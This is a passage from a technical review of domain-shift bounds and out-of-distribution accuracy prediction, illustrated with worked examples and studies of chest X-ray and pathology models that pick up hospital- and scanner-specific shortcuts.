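In addition to the three estimable bounds, Breitholtz and Johansson computed one that requires target labels. It comes from Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, the long version of a 2013 conference paper. They compare pairs of networks drawn from the posterior. When there are only two possible labels, two networks disagree about a case exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If d is the share of cases on which they disagree and e is the share on which both are wrong, their average error is

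R = ½d + e

Developers can measure d in the target without labels, but not e. Leaving out the sampling terms, this identity leads to two of the four bounds:

Additive: R_T ≤ R_S + ½|d_T − d_S| + |e_T − e_S|

Multiplicative: R_T ≤ ½d_T + M × e_S

For example, suppose pairs of networks disagree on 4% of source cases and 10% of target cases, and both are wrong on 4% of source cases and 15% of target cases. The average error is then 6% in the source and 20% in the target. The additive bound is 6 + 3 + 11 = 20%, which equals the true target error, but computing the 11-point term requires target labels. Without that term, the result would be 9%, less than half the true error. With M = 11, the multiplicative bound is 5 + 44 = 49%, because it gives every shared error the maximum weight. The importance-weighted bound weights each error individually, so it would be about 20% before dividing by γ.

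The additive bound depends more on target labels when the posterior has little noise. Networks drawn from such a posterior are nearly identical and rarely disagree, so e is close to the ordinary error, and the term that developers can't observe is almost the entire shift gap.

The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the source and target inputs to the source error. It doesn't require overlap, but it assumes the loss varies smoothly with the input, as measured by the kernel. Developers can't test this assumption without overlap.

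### What the calculation found

Breitholtz and Johansson computed the bounds for LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds. Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were above 100% on both tasks.

With data-dependent priors, some of the bounds became informative. The additive bound was the tightest overall, as expected of a bound that uses target labels, and the importance-weighted bound was close behind. The multiplicative bound was generally looser. The MMD bound was large at the start because the inputs differed so much. Training couldn't reduce that difference, which doesn't depend on the network.

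Breitholtz and Johansson conclude that a tight, computable bound is possible in this setting. Their result shows that such bounds can work for neural networks, but the experiment relied on much that a hospital would lack. If the X-ray source had contained no ChestX-ray14 images, overlap would have failed and the importance-weighted bound would not have applied. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that popular adaptation benchmarks also violate overlap. For example, photographs of house numbers and handwritten digits differ in almost every pixel.

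The guarantee also covers a distribution over networks, not the single network that developers trained. To use it as stated, a hospital would have to draw a new noisy copy of the network for each patient. If the hospital installed the trained network without noise, the theorem wouldn't directly bound that network's error.

### Do the bounds identify the better networks?

A bound too loose to certify a model might still help developers choose between models. Vedantam and colleagues tested this with ordinary training on three datasets from DomainBed: RotatedMNIST (digits rotated by different angles), VLCS (photographs from four collections) and PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). For each choice of source domains, they trained networks with 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They used half of the target data to compute the bounds and the other half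 to measure the error.

The bounds were often loose because of the divergence rather than λ. Vedantam and colleagues measured both in the features that each network had learned. A single classifier could usually do well on the source and target together, so λ was small. But another classifier could easily tell the two domains apart, so the divergence was large.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network represents each image by its shape and brightness. Shape determines the label in both domains, but all source images are bright and all target images are dark. A model that uses only shape makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. A classifier that uses only brightness can separate the domains perfectly, so the divergence term is 1. The bound on the shape model's target error is therefore 100%, although its actual target error is 0, because the divergence term includes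 a difference in brightness that the model ignores.

Vedantam and colleagues calculated rank correlations with the target error to see whether the bounds could rank networks. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of picking the better of two randomly chosen networks, assuming the measure and the error are jointly normal.

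| Measure | Rank correlation with target error | Chance of picking the better network |
|---|---|---|
| H∆H bound, including λ | 0.496 | 67% |
| The same bound without λ | 0.136 | 55% |
| Error on held-out source data | 0.712 | 76% |
| Entropy of predictions on target data | 0.734 | 77% |

Developers without target labels could only use the version in the second row, which is barely better than chance. That version is the source error plus the divergence. The source error alone has a correlation of 0.712, so adding the divergence made the ranking much worse. The H∆H bound in the table is for several source domains, but a version for a single source did about the same, with its correlation falling from 0.509 to 0.152 when λ was left out.

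The divergence did contain some useful information. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted separate weights to the source error and the single-source divergence for each environment, the correlation rose to 0.772. But they chose these weights using known target errors, and the bound's own weights are fixed.

Entropy measures how spread out a network's predicted probabilities are. It is zero if the network gives one label a probability of 100%, and highest if it gives every label the same probability. Unlike the source error, entropy can change with the target. For example, networks trained on digits turned by 30 to 75 degrees had lower entropy and were more accurate on digits turned by 15 degrees than on upright ones.

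The small advantage of entropy over source error came entirely from RotatedMNIST, where the correlation was 0.853 for entropy and 0.744 for source error. Source error did better on VLCS (0.625 against 0.557) and PACS (0.732 against 0.662). About half of the networks were trained on RotatedMNIST. If each dataset counts equally, the averages are 0.69 for entropy and 0.70 for source error. Entropy also comes with no guarantee, since a network can be confident and wrong. Vedantam and colleagues present it as a starting point for future theory, not as a practical tool.

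### Why a tight bound can rank models wrongly

A bound equals the true error plus some slack. The bound is tight if the slack is small, but how well it ranks models depends on how much the slack varies between them.

A vacuous bound can rank networks by target error better than a tighter bound does. Suppose the target errors of a group of networks have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the slack in each of two bounds is unrelated to those errors. If the first bound's slack averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 4, its correlation with the target error is 0.6. If the second bound's slack averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is vacuous, but its correlation is 0.99.

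Vedantam and colleagues found a similar pattern. The H∆H bound for several sources was very tight on RotatedMNIST, with a rank correlation of 0.422, and looser on VLCS, with a rank correlation of 0.567. Both figures include λ, which depends on target labels, so developers without those labels couldn't have computed either.

Slack can also change systematically during training. Suppose a network's target error falls from 12% to 8% over five epochs, while its complexity term rises from 1 to 20 points as its weights move away from the prior. The bound rises from 13% to 28%, so the version with the lowest bound has the highest target error. Breitholtz and Johansson found that stopping at the lowest bound generally didn't give the lowest target error, and they advise against using the bounds to decide when to stop training. The bounds tended to be lower for the types of network that performed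 better, but Breitholtz and Johansson compared only three types and call this result inconclusive.

A term that is the same for every model can't help to rank them at all. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, point out that the H∆H-divergence has this problem when the model class is fixed. It has the same value for a carefully trained network as for one with random weights. (In the experiments on 12,000 networks, it varied because each network had its own features.)

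Sicilia and colleagues compare only the pairs of models that include the chosen one, instead of every pair. This divergence can't be larger than the original and is often smaller. In the earlier example, with source inputs from 0 to 1 and target inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, the original divergence term was 0.5 for every model. The new one is 0.32 for the model with a cut-off of 0.32, and still 0.5 for the model with a cut-off of 1.0. The model with the larger value turned out to be wrong on half of the target inputs.

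This version requires developers to search for the most different model separately for each network they evaluate, and if the search misses it, the estimate is too low. The bound still contains a form of λ. Sicilia and colleagues replace the population version of λ with the lowest combined error on the source and target samples, which is easier to estimate in research but still requires target labels.

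### More recent calculations

Theory published since 2022 still faces many of the same obstacles. Breitholtz's doctoral thesis, *Adaptation under Distributional Shifts in Centralized and Federated settings* (2025), lists bounds from 2024 and 2025 that still contain λ or a similar unobservable term, and others that require an intractable search over the model class. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proposes a measure of concept shift that can be estimated from samples. But without further assumptions, estimating it requires target labels, and developers who have those can also test the model directly.

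Some papers now compute their bounds but compare them only with other bounds. Zou and colleagues did this for the method that divides inputs into cells. They trained models on 500 artificial cases with 100 stable and 100 unstable features. As the models grew, the sampling term of an H∆H-type bound grew too, while theirs stayed constant. Their bound was tighter, but they used 1,000 cells, and with that many the formula in their theorem gives a sampling term of about 500 percentage points for an error rate at 95% confidence. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this calculation couldn't certify any of the models.

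Other researchers use bounds mainly as tools for training or monitoring. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on the PAC-Bayes adaptation bounds of Germain and colleagues and discusses using such a bound as a training objective. Even a vacuous bound can be useful as a training objective if reducing it tends to improve the model.

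In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) compute a bound for a different situation. A hospital wants to replace a working model with one trained on data from new scanners, but the replacement must not do worse on patients scanned with the old ones. Under covariate shift, their bound limits the change in risk on those patients. It is the sum of the two models' sampling errors, the difference between their outputs, and a penalty for the shift in inputs, which is a Wasserstein distance multiplied by a Lipschitz constant.

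Nobody can calculate that constant exactly for a large network, so Anjidani and colleagues estimate it. They sample inputs, measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each one, and take a high percentile of the results, such as the 99th. The bound is guaranteed only if this estimate is at least as large as the true constant, which is the maximum sensitivity over all possible inputs. The 99th percentile will usually be lower than even the sample's maximum, so this condition will usually fail, although the bound may still hold if its other terms are loose enough.

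Developers also have to estimate the Wasserstein distance from samples. In the general result that Anjidani and colleagues use, the allowance for estimation error shrinks very slowly when there are many features. With 100 features, halving that allowance takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many cases.

Anjidani and colleagues call the result a diagnostic. For deciding whether to install an update, they recommend a simpler score that combines only the difference between the models' outputs and the shift in inputs. They report that on image benchmarks this score correlated strongly with the actual change in risk and separated harmful updates from safe ones very well. A hospital could use it to decide which updates to test first on labelled scans from the old machines.

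## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

In the study of 12,000 networks, error on held-out source data ranked the networks better than the divergence bounds did. Other researchers have found an even closer relationship between source and target accuracy. When they plot one against the other for many models, the points often lie close to a straight line. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, can predict target accuracy much more precisely than any of the bounds, but no theorem guarantees that it will hold for the next shift.

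### Fitting the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of domains, they trained the models on source data, measured their accuracy in both domains and fitted

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. This stretches the range near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the error rate.

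Suppose two models have source accuracies of 80% and 90%, and target accuracies of 70% and 80%. On the probit scale, the line through them has slope a = 0.72 and intercept b = −0.08. It predicts a target accuracy of 86.5% for a source accuracy of 95%, and about 94% for a source accuracy of 99%. A line through the untransformed accuracies would predict 89% in the latter case.

The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled target accuracy that the line accounts for.

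| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | A new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
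| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, settings or training time moved it along the line but did not change the line. Training on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images had the same effect.

A distance bound is much less specific. If the distance between two domains is 50 percentage points, a model with 90% source accuracy could have any target accuracy from 40% to 100%.

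Developers need labelled target data to fit a line that predicts target accuracy from accuracy on familiar data, and a line fitted for one hospital may not work for another. Even when R² is high, the line's errors can be too large for choosing between good models. For example, if about two-thirds of the models have target accuracies between 52% and 95% and R² is 0.984, the typical error for a model near 80% is still about 3 percentage points. That may be more than the difference between the two best candidates.

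### Using agreement instead of labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a related pattern that can be measured without target labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, first on source cases and then on target cases. When the networks' source and target accuracies lie along a line, their source and target agreement rates tend to do so too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore fit the agreement line using unlabelled target data, then use it to convert source accuracy into a predicted target accuracy.

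For example, suppose pairs of networks that agree on 80% and 90% of source cases agree on 70% and 80% of target cases, respectively. The agreement line is then the same as the one in the example above, so a network with 95% source accuracy has a predicted target accuracy of 86.5%.

The impossibility argument still applies, because the method would predict the same accuracy in both pneumonia worlds, even for a network that classifies every child correctly in one and incorrectly in the other.

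The method can also fail when all the networks share a mistake. In the earlier two-feature example, feature B agreed with the label 85% of the time in training, on average, and 10% of the time at the new hospital. Suppose every network follows B except for a few random deviations. Any two networks then agree equally often in both places, so the agreement line predicts that accuracy will stay at about 85%, when it actually falls close to 10%.

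### When better source accuracy goes with worse target accuracy

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, did not make source accuracy a better predictor.

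In these results, source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy. Higher source accuracy can also accompany lower target accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues report inverse correlations in several real datasets and argue that earlier studies missed them because they examined a biased selection of models.

A variation on the two-feature example shows how this could happen. Suppose B is right 85% of the time at the training hospital and 60% at the new one, while A is right 75% of the time at both. Suppose also that ordinary training always produces networks that follow B. A fully trained network then scores 85% and 60%, and a half-trained one that guesses at random for half of the patients scores 67.5% and 55%. Plotting accuracy at the new hospital against accuracy at the training hospital for these networks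 gives a rising line. A network that follows A would score 10 points worse than the best B network at the training hospital and 15 points better at the new one, but the plot would not include it because ordinary training never produces one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify three conditions that together can reverse the relationship: the training data contain wrong labels, the network fits all of them, and it has many irrelevant features to fit them with. To reproduce a patient's wrong label, the network has to use some detail that distinguishes that patient from similar ones. Using such details may barely reduce accuracy on source patients, but it can reduce accuracy more if the distribution of those details changes.

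They tested this on an existing version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region helps to predict the label. They trained more than 400 models, all starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet, some on clean labels and some on labels that each had a 50% chance of being corrupted. Higher source accuracy went with higher target accuracy among models that fitted every clean label, but with lower target accuracy among those that fitted every corrupted label. When training stopped before the models had fitted all the corrupted labels, the relationship was still positive, though weaker than with clean labels. In a similar experiment on coloured digits, the relationship was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

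### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem in *Accuracy on the wrong line* concerns a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts "sick" if the total, or score, is positive. Some signal features determine the label perfectly, and the shift leaves them alone. It changes only the nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. Let n be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem requires that

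- each of their weights has a size between τ and M,
- the average shift pushes the score down, by at least γ per unit of total nuisance weight,
- no patient classified as sick has a score above τγn.

If the shifts in different features are independent, with random variation of size σ, and C is the highest score of any patient, then a patient classified as sick in the source changes to "healthy" in the target with probability at least

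1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

If every nuisance weight has size 0.1, each feature shifts by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, σ is 1 and the highest score is 1, then the lower bound is 0 with 20 nuisance features. It is 71% with 40 and 99.97% with 100. Each feature has a small effect, but the effects add up because they are all in the same direction.

More training data can lower accuracy on unfamiliar data when some labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, increasing a dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 cases raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 5,000, and a classifier that fits them all may need more nuisance features. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on unfamiliar data.

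Developers can inspect a linear classifier's weights and scores, but the second condition depends on the direction of the shift. A shift that pushes scores up would put patients classified as healthy at risk of misclassification. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a large target error but not necessary, so a classifier that doesn't meet them may still have one.

### A line made of broken models

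A high R² can also come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters* (2025), Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues studied classifiers that use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They turned each record into a sentence, used a large language model to convert it into a text embedding of 4,096 numbers, and trained ordinary classifiers on the embeddings. They compared 4,615 model configurations, using data from five US states and Puerto Rico.

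Many classifiers that worked on the original tables collapsed when trained on embeddings, giving everyone the same answer. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so classifiers that collapse to the same answer land on the same point of the chart, which can create a line.

Suppose a tenth of the models have collapsed, and average 59% accuracy on the source data and 60% on the target data. The rest average 80% and 78%. Within each group, both accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and among the working models source accuracy is unrelated to target accuracy. A line fitted to all the models still has an R² of about 0.95, because a line from the collapsed models to the centre of the others passes close to every point. Removing the collapsed models would show that the line can't help anyone choose among the rest.

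Mattioli and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the study doesn't show how common it is, but it gives a reason to look at the chart, and at what the models predict, before relying on R².

### When the source of a document predicts its label

Clinical notes from different sites differ in abbreviations and style. If a condition is more common at one site, a classifier can learn to recognise the site's style instead of evidence of the condition. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the link between site and label changes after training, a change they call provenance shift.

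In the training data, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The main test set had the opposite ratio, with the same overall label frequencies and mix of sources. A classifier that used only the source to predict the label would be right about 80% of the time on familiar data and 20% of the time on the main test set.

Models given ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy on the target data of 83% when detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, 37% when predicting death from hospital notes and 51% when detecting hate speech. Across five training runs per task, worst-group accuracy on the source data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on the target data. The five runs differed only in their random seed, while Miller and colleagues' lines cover models with a much wider range of accuracies, so this is weaker evidence against a linear relationship than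 it may seem.

The strength of the shift was a better predictor. For a given model, Tan and colleagues varied how common the label was in each source and plotted worst-group accuracy against the logarithm of the ratio. The R² values for the three tasks were 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. Developers could use such a chart to see how quickly a model's accuracy falls as the shift grows, but they would need to know the ratio at a new site to predict accuracy there. They would also have to assume that the notes themselves look the same as before.

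### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

If a model relies on a shortcut that fails on the target data, better source accuracy should often mean worse target accuracy. On many benchmarks, however, the two rise together. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this doesn't show that shortcuts rarely matter, because most benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would expose them.

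As the two-feature example showed, a shortcut, or spurious feature, can become less reliable in the target and still be worth using, so a benchmark can reward models that rely on it. The benchmark penalises these models only if the shift reverses the link between the spurious feature and the label or weakens it enough. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* also derives this condition. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions for such a shift hold, but most of the leading datasets they audit still show it.

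Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that looks for tubes will do well at any hospital where most of the collapsed lungs in the test set have already been treated. It will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

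By this argument, ordinary training could do best on these benchmarks and still produce models that rely on shortcuts, but the benchmarks are still useful. If models' source and target accuracies fall on a line, and a hospital differs from the source in the same mild way as the benchmark's target, then accuracy on the source should also predict accuracy at that hospital. A benchmark without such a line doesn't necessarily test for shortcuts, since noisy target scores or a poor choice of models could also hide the relationship.

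*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a different explanation for why specialised methods do better on some benchmarks than on others. Datasets such as Colored-MNIST have a simple spurious signal that shifts strongly, which makes it easier to identify and remove. In collections like DomainBed, the shifts are subtle and involve many features. On this account, ordinary training may do well there partly because specialised methods can't find the spurious signal, even if removing it would help. Both explanations could be true, and a benchmark score alone can't distinguish between them.

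A positive correlation between source and target accuracy over a whole target dataset can also hide a negative correlation within part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard target datasets for subsets in which higher source accuracy predicts lower target accuracy. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the target cases.

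Suppose one model is 80% accurate on the source data and another is 90% accurate. On the target data, the second model is more accurate for 40% of patients (80% against 60%) and less accurate for the other 60% (75% against 80%). Its overall target accuracy is 77%, compared with 72% for the first, so a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy slopes upward. But a clinic that treats only the larger group should choose the first model.

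A search through enough subsets will find some falling lines by chance. The cases in these subsets reportedly share recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Finding the subsets required target labels, so a hospital without them couldn't use the same search to identify which of its patients are at risk.

### What does "unseen" mean after pretraining?

Many current models are pretrained on huge general datasets before developers train them for a particular task. A target domain can then be absent from the task data but well represented in the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights.

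Developers might train a network on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in the PACS dataset and test it on the sketches. If the pretraining data included thousands of sketches, a high score shows only that the network can use what it learned from them, not that it can handle a style absent from all its training data.

Pretraining can change the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data, depending on the dataset. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained models followed the same line as other models on CIFAR-10 and FMoW, but a different one on wildlife photographs. A line fitted to models trained from scratch can therefore give the wrong prediction for a pretrained model.

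Pretraining could help by covering more of the possible cases. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that, under its causal assumptions, a model that is optimal on its training distribution is optimal in every domain if that distribution includes every combination of causal and spurious factors. With 20 diseases and 50 types of scanner, that means all 1,000 pairs. But the theorem only covers a model that is exactly optimal. If one pair makes up a millionth of the training distribution, a model that always gets it wrong loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy on that distribution, but it could fail at a hospital where the pair is common.

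Small experiments can test new combinations of familiar values separately from new values, because the researchers control all the training data. Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, trained a model based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue sequences of numbers. Three hidden settings, each with four possible values, determined each sequence, giving 64 combinations. When they trained on some combinations and tested on the rest, the error fell as they trained on more of the 64. When they multiplied the settings by a constant, so that the values were new, the error grew with the size of the change. The experiment is far smaller than commercial pretraining, but it shows that success on new combinations of familiar parts need not extend to unfamiliar parts.

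Large pretrained models can still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used a benchmark of spurious correlations to test models that answer questions about images, and the best model scored 37.9%. The benchmark targets a known weakness, so this score doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary images, and newer models may do better. But it is evidence that scale alone had not solved the problem by mid-2025. The reversed lines on FMoW also came from models pretrained on ImageNet.

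If a model performs well because its pretraining data included similar cases, it is as useful to a hospital as any other accurate model, provided that the data also covered patients like the hospital's own. But public benchmark images are more likely than a hospital's private scans to be in the pretraining data, so a benchmark score may overstate how well the model will do on those scans. The hospital often can't check, because many companies don't publish their pretraining data. Scans that have never been public give a fairer test, although they may still closely resemble images from other hospitals that the model was trained on.

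## Which assumptions fail on medical data?

Researchers have long tested medical models on data from hospitals not used in training, a practice called external validation. In a few of these studies, they also looked for the causes of any change in performance, and those causes can be matched to the assumptions behind the bounds.

### How often does performance fall?

Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarises a systematic review of external validation in radiology. Of the deep-learning algorithms the review covered, 81% did worse on external data than on data from their original source. The drop was at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and at least 0.10 for 24%, on a scale from 0 to 1.

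About half of the algorithms therefore lost less than 0.05 or nothing. Chance probably explains some of the small drops, because an algorithm tested on two samples from the same population would score lower on the second about half the time. Drops of 0.10 are harder to attribute to chance unless the external samples were small. The review covers only algorithms with a published external test, and these may not be typical of the algorithms hospitals use.

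Many such studies report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC can also help identify the type of shift. Under label shift, sick patients' scores have the same distribution at both hospitals, as do healthy patients' scores, so the AUC stays the same however common the disease is. If the AUC changes by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed.

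### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested neural networks trained on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. The test X-rays came from other patients at those hospitals and from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

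| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on the other site's data than on data from their own site. A change in prevalence alone can't explain these drops, since it wouldn't change the AUC. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH model).

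Zech and colleagues also set a threshold at each test site that would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At that threshold, the Mount Sinai model wrongly flagged 57% of healthy patients at Mount Sinai, 82% at NIH and 91% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because it depends on the scores of a few sick patients, but it shows how much a moderate difference in AUC can matter to a screening programme.

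The AUC of 0.931 in the last row is high because pneumonia prevalence differed between the hospitals. At each hospital separately, the pooled model was about as good as the model trained only on that hospital's data. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random from the pooled test set, nearly three-quarters of the time the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by their hospital's prevalence, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

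A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right about 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. In a sample of NIH X-rays, nearly three-quarters of the regions of an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

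For a model class rich enough to include a classifier that can tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart, the H∆H-divergence term is above 0.999. The bound on the error rate is then at least 99.9%, although the AUC fell by only 0.055 in one direction and 0.085 in the other. Reweighting doesn't help either, because almost no X-ray from one hospital could be mistaken for one from the other. The NIH images also appear in Breitholtz and Johansson's artificial mixture, where overlap held only by design.

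To test whether the models were exploiting the hospital's identity, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC on pooled test data | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
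| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that a difference in prevalence leads models to use the hospital's identity, and that doing so raises their scores on ordinary held-out tests. The evidence that it made them perform worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Of the three models in the first table, the one trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 on pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana, but its Indiana AUC was still the highest. The drop was large mainly because the pooled AUC was inflated. Choosing the model with the smallest drop would have meant rejecting the one that performed best in Indiana.

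### A marker that looks invariant

A model that relies on a hospital marker can also satisfy the constraint in invariant risk minimisation, which compares patients with the same features at different source hospitals. If each marker occurs at only one hospital, there are no such patients to compare. A model that predicts a 34.2% risk for everyone with Mount Sinai's marker and a 1.2% risk for everyone with the NIH marker is the best possible model on that feature at both hospitals, so it satisfies the constraint. But it cannot sensibly predict risk at a third hospital with its own marker.

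Training and using a model at a single hospital may not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy on the test images. Prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted. If the hospital bought new scanners or moved the old ones, a model that relied on this difference could fail even if the patients stayed the same.

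Some relations hold at every hospital but are unhelpful. Doctors use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a model could learn that portable X-rays are more likely to show pneumonia. Zech and colleagues point out that models using such signs of medical practice may generalise well but have little clinical value. An invariance guarantee could be correct for such a model, but the model would be relying on something doctors already know, that the patient was too ill to move.

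### The same patients on different scanners

Hospitals with different equipment usually have different patients too, so it is hard to measure the effect of the equipment alone. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, dealt with this by comparing several slides from each patient. They studied pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular task.

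Henriksen and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of eight foundation models to predict survival in colorectal cancer, and tested them on 2,875 patients from a clinical trial. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in the UK, and another prepared in Norway and usually scanned on five scanners. The patient's outcome is the same for every slide, so prevalence and diagnostic criteria can't explain any difference in the predictions. The remaining explanations are the piece of tissue, its preparation and the scanner.

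For six of the foundation models, two images from the same patient received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. Agreement was about 86% for Phikon-v2 and about 80% for Hibou-L. When a classifier gives different yes-or-no predictions for the same patient, one must be wrong. With 80% agreement, the error rates on the two sets of images therefore add up to at least 20%. But the errors could be split evenly between the two sets, so low agreement doesn't by itself show that the classifier is less accurate on one laboratory's slides.

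The scanners also affected the embeddings consistently across patients. Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from embeddings of one group of patients, then tested it on another group. Its average accuracy was at least 98.6% for every foundation model, so the overlap assumption again fails almost completely.

Penalising classifiers for giving different outputs when the same tissue was scanned on different scanners reduced the problem without changing the foundation models. Agreement rose above 95% for all the foundation models except Hibou-L and Phikon-v2, and predictions of survival were as accurate as before or better. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the average AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Too heavy a penalty made predictions worse, and the best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the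 model and task.

This method also assumes an invariance, but invariance between scanners is easier to defend than invariance between hospitals, because the same tissue has the same correct label whichever scanner produces the image. The method protects only against scanner differences similar to those in the training set.

### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Pathology models can still encode which hospital an image came from, although developers hoped that pretraining on large and varied collections would make medical models less sensitive to the source of their data. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres and five types of cancer. A simple classifier using the embeddings of Phikon-v2 could identify the centre with 99.3%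 accuracy but the type of cancer with only 83%.

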